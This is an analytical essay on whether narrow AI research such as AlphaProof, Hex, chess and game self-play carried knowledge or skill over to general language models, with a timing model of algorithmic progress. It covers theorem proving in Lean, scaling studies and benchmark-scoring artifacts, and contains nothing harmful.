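Hassabis says AlphaGo inspired the approach behind the 2025 gold, and he describes AlphaProof as a foundation for the company's general models. Latent Space's podcast interview with Yi Tay, *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore* (2026), seems to contradict this. Tay was one of four researchers who led the training of the Olympiad model, and according to the published summary, the interview explains why the team "threw away AlphaProof".

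In the transcript, the host talks about throwing AlphaProof away. Tay doesn't object to the phrase, but says more mildly that the team wanted to use Gemini from start to finish, with no second system. He says other people made this decision and he joined only to train the model, so he can't say what alternatives they weighed. His explanation is that a company could keep building specialized systems indefinitely, such as one for mathematics and another for chemistry, but eventually it wants one model for everything, with outside tools for whatever the model really can't learn.

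Both accounts can be true, because a team can drop a system and keep some of what it learned from building it. The 2025 entry had no translation into Lean, no search over tactics and no separate geometry program. It probably had no training during the contest either, since Tay says his group handed over a finished model, which other people ran on the problems as they came out. Luong and Lockhart say that Google DeepMind was still working on its formal proof systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry.

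It is harder to say what the company kept. Deep Think trains by RL on its own attempts, as AlphaProof does, and Tay considers this the core idea of modern RL for language models. But OpenAI and DeepSeek had already trained o1 and R1 in the same general way. Tay distinguishes the current kind of RL from "old school RL" and says he had almost no background in RL when he returned to Google, so at least one of the people who trained the model hadn't learned RL by working on games.

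Deep Think also uses what Luong and Lockhart call parallel thinking, in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them. This looks a little like tree search and may be what Hassabis has in mind. Tay instead connects it with self-consistency, an idea from language model research that requires no tree or value network. A model answers a question several times, and the answers on which its attempts converge are treated as more reliable.

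The training data are a better candidate. Luong and Lockhart say that the team used new RL techniques to train the model on more "multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data", and gave it a collection of high-quality solutions. The company already had a huge stock of problems and machine-checked proofs from AlphaProof, and some of this was probably useful. In a 2025 talk summarized by AI Engineer, Google's Logan Kilpatrick cited AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry as specialized work that had improved the main Gemini models in mathematics and geometry. His claim is more specific than Hassabis's, but the summary doesn't identify what the main models received or how much they improved.

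The extra data may have made little difference to the medal. According to Epoch AI, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported getting a gold-level result from the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro without further training, by organizing how it worked on each problem. If AlphaProof's data helped, the benefit was either already in the ordinary model or not needed for these five problems.

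Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement named three leaders and 16 key contributors for AlphaProof. Four of those 19 people are also credited as leads or key contributors in the 2025 announcement: Edward Lockhart, who helped coordinate the 2025 team; Aja Huang, who also co-wrote the first AlphaGo paper; Miklós Horváth; and Lei Yu. None of AlphaProof's three leaders is among them. By contrast, all eight people credited with developing AlphaGeometry 2 were on the 2025 team.

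The same credits suggest a more direct ancestor than AlphaProof. In 2024, Google DeepMind also tested a third system, built on Gemini, that worked on the Olympiad problems in ordinary language. The company reported only that the results "showed great promise". Thang Luong led that work and AlphaGeometry 2, and a year later he led the Deep Think effort. The general system that won gold therefore looks more like the next stage of a project that ran alongside AlphaProof than like AlphaProof's successor.

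### OpenAI as a comparison

OpenAI got the same score without building a system like AlphaProof. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the three core team members describe a two-month sprint that built on the company's existing models and infrastructure. Alex Wei had developed the main technique, which made RL work better on tasks whose results are hard to check. AlphaProof had avoided this problem by using Lean. The OpenAI team chose not to use Lean because, in Wei's words, "a lot more of the world can be approached with informal reasoning" than anyone can formalize.

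OpenAI can't have copied AlphaProof's method in any detail, because Google DeepMind didn't publish the full method until four months after the contest. The silver medal could still have encouraged OpenAI to try, but the company already had that ambition. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, remembers that an Olympiad gold was on the slides when Sam Altman pitched OpenAI to Sequoia in 2021.

Wei and Noam Brown had both worked on a narrow system, the Diplomacy player Cicero. Brown says that such projects took years, and that the effort taught him to avoid building more of them. With AI moving so fast, another system for a single task no longer seemed to him the best use of time. The team instead used general techniques for longer thinking, for tasks that are hard to check and for running many attempts in parallel. Brown had learned the value of thinking time from poker, so games probably had some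 influence on this work.

AlphaProof may have helped Google DeepMind achieve its 2025 result, but it can't have been essential to solving the problems, because a laboratory without it solved the same ones on the same day. It may also have contributed to harder mathematics, where the two companies' results are more difficult to compare.

### What AlphaProof took from general models

The influence of general language models on AlphaProof is much easier to document than the reverse. AlphaProof's training started from a pretrained language model, and a Gemini model supplied its problems by translating them into formal language. Google DeepMind says that a shortage of human-written formal data had held back earlier work on machine learning with formal languages. AlphaZero's algorithm had been public since 2017, but only language models provided a network that could suggest plausible tactics and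 a translator that could make up for the shortage of problems. AlphaGeometry 2 borrowed less from general models, because its language model used Gemini's design but was trained from scratch on artificial geometry data.

The dependence has since grown. In May 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Nexus, which proved nine open problems from the list left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes four versions of it:

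- The simplest runs Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop. The model writes proof steps, Lean checks them, and the error messages go into the next attempt.
- Another can also ask the original AlphaProof to fill in missing parts of a proof.
- A third keeps a shared population of proof sketches, which other Gemini models rate for plausibility and novelty.
- The full version combines all of these.

The team solved the nine problems with the full version, then found that the simplest version could solve them too, although *Eureka* (2026) notes that it did so at greater cost on the hardest ones. AlphaProof had gone from being the system that entered the contest to an optional tool for a general model.

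Aarhus University, where one of the Nexus co-authors works, describes the strongest current mathematical systems, both formal and informal, as typically a layer of software around a leading general model. Such a prover's output is still narrow, but a good part of its ability comes from a model that can do many other things, so sharing only the surrounding software passes on rather little of that ability.

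### General models as provers

Two studies from late 2026 measured how little that software needs to do. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) gave general models a simple way to work with Lean and no plan to follow. The model edits a file, and Lean immediately returns any errors and the goals that remain. When the model submits a proof, a separate program checks it against the original statement. If the proof fails, the model continues from the same file with a summary of what has and hasn't worked. This repeats until the proof passes or the money runs out.

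With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this loop solved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad. It also proved eight statements that a public collection of formal conjectures had listed as open. AlphaProof had solved 50 of 100 research conjectures whose answers mathematicians already knew. In h1, DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, matched that with a spending limit of about 30 cents per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78.

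AlphaProof is an older system, so those scores reflect both better methods and newer models. Moalla and colleagues also compared systems using the same language model. On five open Erdős problems, h1 did better than the full AlphaProof Nexus when they considered both success and cost. The second comparison used the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. Numina, an earlier system, had needed a special arrangement of cooperating agents and a $1,000 budget to solve it, while GPT-5.2 solved it in h1 for $81.52.

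Moalla and colleagues read their results as another case of Sutton's bitter lesson. But the connection to Lean mattered a great deal in their own tests, so some engineering for the task still helps, even if a specialized search does not. Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in another simple loop but overtook it in h1 at the same budget, thanks to more efficient use of tools and stored text.

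*Eureka*, a public proving service, reached a similar result in November 2026. With a newer DeepSeek model and no training for the task, it proved 670 of 672 past Putnam problems. It also completed 850 of 866 program-checking tasks, so the ability extends to software. The 2025 Olympiad could not settle whether general models had overtaken AlphaProof at formal proof in Lean, the task it was built for, but together these results show that they have.

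### From plausible proofs to checked ones

When general models moved from contests to research in early 2026, they mostly worked in ordinary language. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes Aletheia, an agent built on Deep Think. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, another checks it for flaws, and a third revises it if the flaws are small. If a flaw is serious, Aletheia starts over. It can also report that it has failed, which saved the mathematicians time. The team ran it on 700 open Erdős problems, and it solved four on its own.

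The wrong answers show what a checker that works in ordinary language can miss. Graders marked 200 of the candidate solutions as correct or incorrect, and *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 13 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". *LeanMarathon* proposes using Lean to catch such errors. Its system converted a paper that grew out of one of Aletheia's four solutions into 8,513 lines of Lean with no steps missing.

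Informal checking was still common that February, when mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof. Entrants had a week to get their AI models to answer ten research-level questions. The models solved more than half of them with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that the company passed answers back and forth between its model and ChatGPT to verify them, and that people chose the best of a few attempts for some problems.

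Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that in May an unreleased general model from OpenAI solved the planar unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a flat arrangement can be exactly one unit apart. That month, a new AI-generated counterexample discussed on the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, at first had no Lean version, according to the passage skybrian quotes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*.

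By August, OpenAI had announced that an internal version of Astra, its next general model, had solved ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that each solution came with a Lean certificate and an account of the model's reasoning. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that OpenAI said each solution cost less than $2,000 but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

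In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous result so far. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper in English. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted every step. People could accept the proof that quickly only because a machine could check it, since no person could have read it in a day.

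Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but that may not be the statement mathematicians care about. Moalla and colleagues found several such mistakes when h1 produced suspiciously short disproofs. One was a disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which was proved in 2003; the Lean version had left out a necessary condition. AlphaProof could still learn from a mistranslated problem, but a proof of the mistranslation doesn't show whether the original theorem is true.

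### Tool or reward

Formal checking has clearly returned as a tool. In h1 and *Eureka*, Lean's messages are added to the text that the model reads, and the model's weights stay the same. Brown anticipated this in 2025, when he said that general AI could benefit from working with a narrow system for formal mathematics, as human mathematicians do. AlphaProof also used successful checks to update its network. If the developers of today's general models do the same, they are using AlphaProof's central method, whether or not they got it from AlphaProof.

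There is little public evidence either way. *Eureka* involved no special training, but DeepSeek may have rewarded its model for Lean proofs before releasing it. The "theorem-proving data" in Gemini's training could be formal, informal or both. The host of Latent Space suggested to Tay that RL might have taught Gemini to do the Lean checker's work in its chain of thought. Tay answered only that a model can absorb some of what a tool does, as language models gradually learned to do arithmetic. He later said that long proofs are hard to verify without converting them to Lean, then stopped because he wasn't sure what he was allowed to say.

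Williams estimates that the 17 million lines for the Riemann hypothesis are probably more than all the Lean people have ever written. With so few human examples to imitate, general models must have become fluent in Lean partly in some other way. Training on proofs that Lean accepts is an obvious possibility, but skill in other programming languages might also carry over, and a model can correct many mistakes by reading error messages.

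Rewarding a model for valid Lean proofs could improve it only at mathematics, so confirming that developers use such rewards would not show that the rewards increase general capability. A laboratory could test this by training two copies of the same general model, one with Lean rewards and one without, and comparing them on tasks such as planning or scientific argument, where a proof checker cannot help.

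## What experiments on board games teach about training language models

If Lean rewards made a general model better at planning, the model would have learned a skill in a narrow domain and used it elsewhere. Researchers can also learn from a narrow domain, such as board games, and apply that knowledge when they train a general model, even if the model is never trained on games.

Showing that knowledge transferred from a game requires different evidence from showing that skill did. For knowledge, the pattern that researchers found in the game must also hold for general models, and developers must act on it. For skill, a model must do better on tasks unlike the game, and the experimenters must rule out other reasons for the higher score. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction within game research, between a training procedure that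 works on many games and a trained program that can play a game it has never seen. DreamerV3 is an example of the former, since it used one set of training settings on more than 150 tasks but learned a separate model for each.

### The price of thinking time in Hex

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. A larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules, which is convenient for experiments. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Training took about 500 hours on single gaming graphics cards. Jones saved 2,800 copies of the networks at different stages of training and rated them by having them play one another.

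Strength followed a similar S-shaped curve on every board. On the rising part of the curve, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points, so a program trained with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two games in three. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Curves fitted to the small boards predicted the curves for larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as Jones added more small boards.

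Jones then varied the number of positions the trained programs searched before each move, from 1 to 512. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program needed only about one fifteenth of the inference compute to reach the same strength. If a program searches 512 positions per move, one with ten times the training compute can match it by searching about 34, and one with a hundred times can match it by searching about 2. The saving stops once a program searches only one position per move.

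Jones was surprised that training and search during a game could replace each other so easily. He suggested that this is because search only has to improve the move in one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position it might face. How much of one replaces the other matters commercially because a company pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model.

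Jones credits the idea for this second experiment to Jared Kaplan, a language model researcher who had measured how such models improve with scale. Jones also thanks Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. So at least three people who worked on general models were in contact with the project, although their advice doesn't show that they used its results.

Other researchers soon used the Hex study without building a Hex program. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a general formula for scaling curves. Applied to Jones's measurements, the formula accurately predicted how strong a Hex program would become with more search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites the Hex study's trade-off between training and inference compute, along with a later study that found similar curves in Connect Four and Pentago. It compares these results with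 the scaling laws of language models, which also let developers choose the best model size for a budget before training. In 2024, Snell and colleagues measured how far extra inference compute can replace a larger language model in mathematics, and they cited the Hex study as earlier work on the same trade-off.

Those citations show that the finding reached people who study reasoning in language models, but not that it changed what anyone built. OpenAI's experiments with school maths problems, published later in 2021, showed directly that inference compute is valuable for text. Jones measured an exchange rate and gave evidence that it holds smoothly over a wide range. A language model developer can't use the figure of one fifteenth, because language models spend inference compute on longer text instead of more board positions. But the result gives the developer reason to expect that such a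 rate exists and can be measured with small, cheap models.

### Chess as a small copy of language model training

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study how a language model developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between pretraining and RL. Studying this with text would mean pretraining many large models and running RL on each, which is prohibitively expensive. Pretraining text is also so varied that researchers can't easily tell which abilities came from it and which from RL. Chess experiments cost less, and a program can check every move.

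The team copied the usual stages of language model training:

1. In pretraining, networks of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, learned to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. Four tokens describe each move, and the whole vocabulary has 81 tokens.
2. In fine-tuning, the networks learned to write out reasoning before they answered a chess puzzle. The reasoning consists of possible continuations of the game, one after another, so it is a chain of thought in chess moves without any words.
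3. In RL, the networks attempted puzzles and received a reward of 1 if every move matched the only correct solution, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm was GRPO, which DeepSeek also used for R1.

The last two stages used puzzles from a collection of 156,000, and the team tested the trained networks on 1,480 others. For the main experiment, the team trained networks of four sizes, between 20 million and 680 million parameters, stopped pretraining at various points, and ran RL from each. This gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

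A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would do after RL. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in games it hasn't seen. Ranking the models by loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by puzzles solved after a given amount of RL. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 with little RL and 0.99 with the most. Pretraining loss was a better guide to results after a lot of RL than to results before any RL.

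Shen and colleagues summarize the relationship in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the share of puzzles that a model solves on the first attempt, and L is its pretraining loss. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the computation spent on RL. C₀ is a reference amount of computation, fixed at 10²⁰ operations. The function f gives the expected R at C₀, and g gives the gain in R from each tenfold increase in C.

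With the team's fitted values for moderately hard puzzles, lowering the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises f from about 14% to 24%. Using ten times as many pretraining tokens raises g by about 1.7 percentage points. A model with more pretraining therefore reaches a higher score with the same amount of RL and gains more from additional RL.

The best share of computation for RL grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. When the budget was small, extra RL couldn't make up for a model that had barely learned chess. As the budget grew, further pretraining helped less and less, and RL became the better use of the remaining computation. The fitted formula gives a similar trend across model sizes, with RL's share rising from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice to 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model is best.

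RL helped less when a model had several attempts. For the larger models, it hardly changed the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 tries, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute. To find out why, the team compared the probabilities models gave each move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could build on even a slight tendency towards the correct move, sometimes lifting that move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves the model had favoured from the start.

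### From chess to mathematics

The chess result matters little for general models unless it also holds outside chess, so Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with text. They pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, most of them mathematical, and saved 14 versions at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each version and trained it with RL on maths problems. Lower pretraining loss again predicted better results after RL, and versions with more pretraining improved faster.

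All 14 versions had the same number of parameters, so the test did not measure the effect of model size. The evidence that the best RL share rises, probably the finding developers would most like to know about, comes only from chess. Shen and colleagues describe the mathematical result as early evidence.

A developer of general models could use the study's results without using the chess models. Pretraining loss is known before RL begins, so it could help the developer choose between several pretrained models without running RL on all of them. The developer could also fit the same formula to small models trained on its own data, and use it to decide when to switch from pretraining to RL. The chess models, which the team has released, can only play chess, but the study was about training general models from the beginning, and the team writes that building the strongest chess model was not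 its goal.

Applying the numbers from chess directly to language models would be a mistake. The exponent that describes how fast loss falls with more data is 0.68 in chess and about 0.28 in language, so the best balance between data and model size also differs. Chess also has exact rewards and requires no knowledge of the world. Even in chess, the best share of training to give to reinforcement learning isn't sharply defined, because many nearby shares score almost as well.

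Predictions for larger models are less reliable as well. Shen and colleagues left out all the runs of one model size at a time and predicted them from the rest. The typical error was between 1.3 and 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes, but 4.8 for the largest. Leading language models are far larger than any model in the study. The formula also has scores rising without limit as RL increases, whereas real scores level off. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models' scores were already close to leveling off.

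There is no public evidence that any company has changed how it trains models because of this study, which appeared in July 2026. The largest laboratories may have learned more about the same question from their own training runs on text. Smaller developers, who can't afford such runs, probably have more to gain from the chess results.

### Training language models on games

Skill transfer works differently, because the model that learns the game must already be able to do other things. AlphaZero's chess network can't get better at algebra, since it takes in board positions and outputs moves. A language model that plays chess in text can attempt an algebra problem afterwards. In these experiments, then, the game is narrow, but the model was already general before it learned the game.

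*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on three simple text games: tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game about trading resources. One model played both sides and learned from wins and losses with the REINFORCE rule. The team used a separate baseline for each game and each player to account for advantages unrelated to skill, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. Without these baselines, the model gradually stopped writing any reasoning, and its maths score fell from 35% to 12%.

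The team then tested the models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two with questions from science and other subjects. It also trained copies of the models by imitation on 25,000 winning games that a larger model had played. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
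| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The last two rows matter more for today's general models than the striking ten-point gain from three simple games. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason, gained only 1.4. The large gains were in base models, which any sensible further training would probably improve. For the two Qwen models, imitation alone produced a gain more than half as large as the gain from self-play.

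Self-play worked better than the other ways of using the games. Models that played against random moves collapsed. Models that always played against the same version of Google's Gemini improved at first and then stopped, apparently because they had found ways to exploit that opponent. Liu and colleagues also had another language model label the reasoning in games and in maths solutions. Case analysis, which means working through separate possibilities, appeared in 72% of late games and 71% of maths solutions. This fits the claim that the habit carried over from games to maths, but case analysis is also an ordinary way to do maths, and the labels don't show that it led to the correct answers.

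In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text, on two visual games. In Snake, it had to name the best and the worst next move for a snake on a 10×10 grid. In Rotation, it had to decide whether an object had turned by 90° or 180°. After training on both games, the model's average score rose from 54.9% to 81.7% on arithmetic questions about scenes of simple objects and from 44.8% to 57.1% on geometry. Its average on general visual mathematics rose only from 47.7% to 50.6%, and its scores on ordinary image tasks stayed about the same.

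The controls make it likely that learning to play well caused the improvement. In the Snake experiments, RL with correct labels raised the average over the three kinds of test from 49.1% to 62.3%. With random labels, the average after training was 49.4%, although the model still had to give its answer in the same form. Imitation on the same data lowered the average to 47.2%. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports the same pattern for synthetic logic problems, where RL with correct rewards transferred but imitation and RL with rewards unrelated to correctness did not.

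The small gain in mathematics is harder to credit to Snake itself, because the prompts also contained advice written by GPT-4o, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple along the grid. Xie and colleagues found that Snake training raised the maths average from 47.7% to 49.4% with this advice, but only to 48.0% without it. The improvement on the scenes was nearly as large without the advice. But three models that other teams had trained from the same starting point on mathematics or other reasoning data scored between 79% and 83% on those scenes, so the improvement did not require training on games.

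Puzzles can produce a larger gain in mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning and RL on logic puzzles alone, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 36% of very hard olympiad problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 16%. An earlier puzzle study had mixed maths problems into the training, so its gains could have come from those. Logic puzzles and tic-tac-toe contain little mathematical knowledge, so the most likely explanation is that this kind of training helps a model use what it learned in pretraining.

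### When a better score is not a better answer

Some of these gains may come from how benchmark software extracts answers. The software usually has to find the answer in the model's text, and it often looks in a "box", a formatting command that mathematicians use to frame a final result. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example in which a model chose the correct option both before and after RL. The model stated the answer in a sentence before RL and put the letter in a box afterwards, so software that checked only boxes counted only the second answer.

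That software measured a gain of 30.6 percentage points in the model's accuracy on 500 science questions after RL, while a program that could read both forms of answer measured a gain of 9.8 points. Lyu compared four 7-billion-parameter models before and after RL on mathematics, and found that 82% of their reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from the answer format. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained by a different method, almost none of the gain came from the format.

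Lyu did not test models trained on games, but SPIRAL's models also learned to put their moves in a box. The gain from learning the format is probably smaller for SPIRAL, because only two of its eight benchmarks are multiple choice, and on those the team showed the untrained Qwen models worked examples first. On ordinary maths problems, Lyu found almost no format gain when software read the answer from the box, because the untrained models already used one.

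A similar problem may affect one comparison in *Play to Generalize*. Xie and colleagues report that their game-trained model beat MM-Eureka, a model trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points in geometry. On one of the two geometry tests, MM-Eureka scored 3.8%, while the untrained model scored 45.6%. It is hard to believe that training on mathematics did so much damage, and it seems more likely that the scoring failed to read MM-Eureka's answers. On general visual mathematics, the game-trained model and MM-Eureka were only half a point apart.

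A later test of SPIRAL gave worse results than the original. *Stratagem* (2026) compares SPIRAL with a new self-play method, meant to make the reasoning less specific to the game, on Qwen3-4B-Base. On AMC-23, a set of 40 problems from an American maths competition, the untrained model scored 50%, SPIRAL 45% and the new method 60%. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% with SPIRAL on the same set. Their figures average 32 attempts, while SPIRAL's five-point drop from the untrained model in the later test could be just two problems on a single attempt.

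The difference on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, is less likely to be due to chance. SPIRAL scored about 71% in the *Stratagem* comparison and 78.2% in the original. Researchers who propose a new method have little reason to get the best results from an older one, so the lower score doesn't clearly show that the original result failed to replicate. *Stratagem* also reports gains from game training, and the two papers disagree mainly about which method produces them and how large they are.

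### Experience that did not carry over in Minecraft

*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of transfer and found no reliable benefit. Its agents played Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and make tools, and kept a record of what they had learned. The researchers then reset the world and emptied the agents' inventories, so that only the record could help with the next task. They compared four conditions: no earlier experience, experience of a related task, experience of an unrelated task, and related experience in a shuffled order.

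Related experience did not help in either tool test. Agents completed 15% of the stages of a stone-tool task with no earlier experience and 5% with related experience. For wooden tools, they completed 32% and 20%. In a third test, which used different kinds of wood, they completed 40% with or without related experience and 50% with shuffled experience. The team ran each condition only five times, and the results are uncertain enough that the true effect could be positive, negative or zero.

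This result doesn't contradict SPIRAL, which changed the model's weights through thousands of games and tested it on mathematics. Song and colleagues gave agents a record of earlier play and tested them on more Minecraft. The most relevant lesson of their result for the other experiments is the value of the unrelated condition. If a language model improves as much after RL on some other easily checked task as it does after poker, the improvement isn't specific to poker.

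The Minecraft agents were also too weak for a demanding test of transfer. In a separate test without any earlier experience, the best agent completed 8.4% of the stages on average. Most attempts ended before the agent had made sticks, an early requirement for making tools, so experience of the later steps had little chance to help.

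## How much sooner narrow research brought general capability

Developers of language models adopted the PPO algorithm from work on simulated robots and Atari games, but this doesn't show that the work brought general AI any sooner. Whether it did depends on when developers needed such a method and when they would have found one without the narrow research.

### A timing model

Suppose that narrow research produces an idea in year *n*, that other people would otherwise have found it in year *g*, and that general models become good enough to use it in year *u*. With the narrow research, general models benefit from the later of *n* and *u*. Without it, they benefit from the later of *g* and *u*. The time saved is

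gain = max(*g*, *u*) − max(*n*, *u*)

The years below are illustrative, although 2017 is when AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero appeared.

| | n | g | u | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others find the idea before general models can use it | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 | None |
| Others find it after general models can use it | 2017 | 2025 | 2023 | 2 years |
| General models can use it as soon as it appears | 2026 | 2030 | 2023 | 4 years |

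In the first and last rows, the narrow researchers are four years ahead of everyone else. Their lead saves no time in the first row, because others catch up before the idea is used, but it saves the full four years in the last. Now that general models are strong, a new idea from narrow research could therefore save more time than an equally original idea did in 2017.

Nobody can observe *g*, and using a single best guess for it can give the wrong gain. If *g* is equally likely to be 2019 or 2027, the average gain in each of the first two rows is two years, because the gain is four years in one case and can't fall below zero in the other. Using the average value of *g*, 2023, would give a gain of zero in both rows.

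The value of *g* also depends on which research we imagine removing. A laboratory weighing up one project needs the value of *g* without that project. Without DeepMind's project, *g* for AlphaGo Zero's training loop would still have been 2017, because Anthony, Tian and Barber independently found much the same loop while also working on a board game. A government weighing up a rule for the whole field needs the value of *g* without any research on games, which is the year in which someone working on text would have thought of training a model on its own best answers.

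Narrow research can change *u* as well. The transformer came from machine translation research. Without the transformer, language models would probably have taken longer to become strong enough for reinforcement learning (RL), and it would then have taken longer to apply AlphaZero's ideas to them.

### When language models were ready for reinforcement learning

Chess experiments by Shen and colleagues confirmed that RL needs a good pretrained model to start from, so *u* depends on when such models appeared. It also differs between methods. OpenAI was already using PPO with human feedback in 2022, while training a model to reason at length on verifiable rewards came later.

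Two OpenAI models help date that second step. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from RL. A base model about as good as GPT-4o was therefore enough for RL to produce much of that gain. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so *u* for this kind of training is probably no later than that.

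*u* could be a year earlier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models on a common scale of capability. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 scores 2.51. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is small compared with the gap between GPT-4o and o3, so the original GPT-4 may have been strong enough to benefit a lot from the same training. 2023 is therefore a reasonable guess for *u*, but nobody has published the result of training the original GPT-4 in this way.

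Pretraining loss would be a natural measure of readiness. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on the later RL stage and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Developers who knew the loss at which RL starts to produce gains could date *u* from their own records.

A single year is a simplification in any case. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for an extreme case in which algorithms need computation to be useful:

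C = min(A, T) · T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. While A is smaller than T, better algorithms raise C. Once A exceeds T, further improvements to the algorithms have no effect on C until T increases. The effect of real methods is less abrupt, and they may help a little at first and more as models grow.

A company may also need time to learn to use a method well after its models are ready for it. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale RL for reasoning. Others attribute Anthropic's to help from AI coding agents. On Ho and colleagues' scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly ahead of GPT-4o in June 2024, so a weaker base model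 can't easily explain the delay. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic needed an extra year or more to get the full benefit of the method, even though its models were ready and the main idea was public. Engineering would then have limited progress, and finding the idea earlier would have saved less time than the formula implies.

### Where measured progress comes from

Estimates of algorithmic progress ask how much less computation developers need each year to reach the same result. Ho and colleagues start from 1,324 benchmark scores by 179 models. They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores. They then assume that

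C = k · log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Models in one family, such as Meta's first Llama models, share the same training recipe and therefore the same b. Comparing the small and large members of a family gives k, which averages 0.168 over three Llama families. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) each year, which is about 6.

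At fixed compute, that rate would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year. Leading models gained 0.55, so algorithms supplied slightly more than half of the improvement. The three Llama families give different values of k, so the plausible range is very wide, from no gain to a factor of 50 a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* instead tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and gets a factor of about 60.

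Anthropic gives algorithms even more weight. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. His colleague Sam McCandlish also attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

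These figures can't be divided between narrow and general research. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out, economists usually measure algorithmic progress as the growth in capability that compute doesn't explain. That remainder includes the effects of better data, better networks, RL and anything else that helped.

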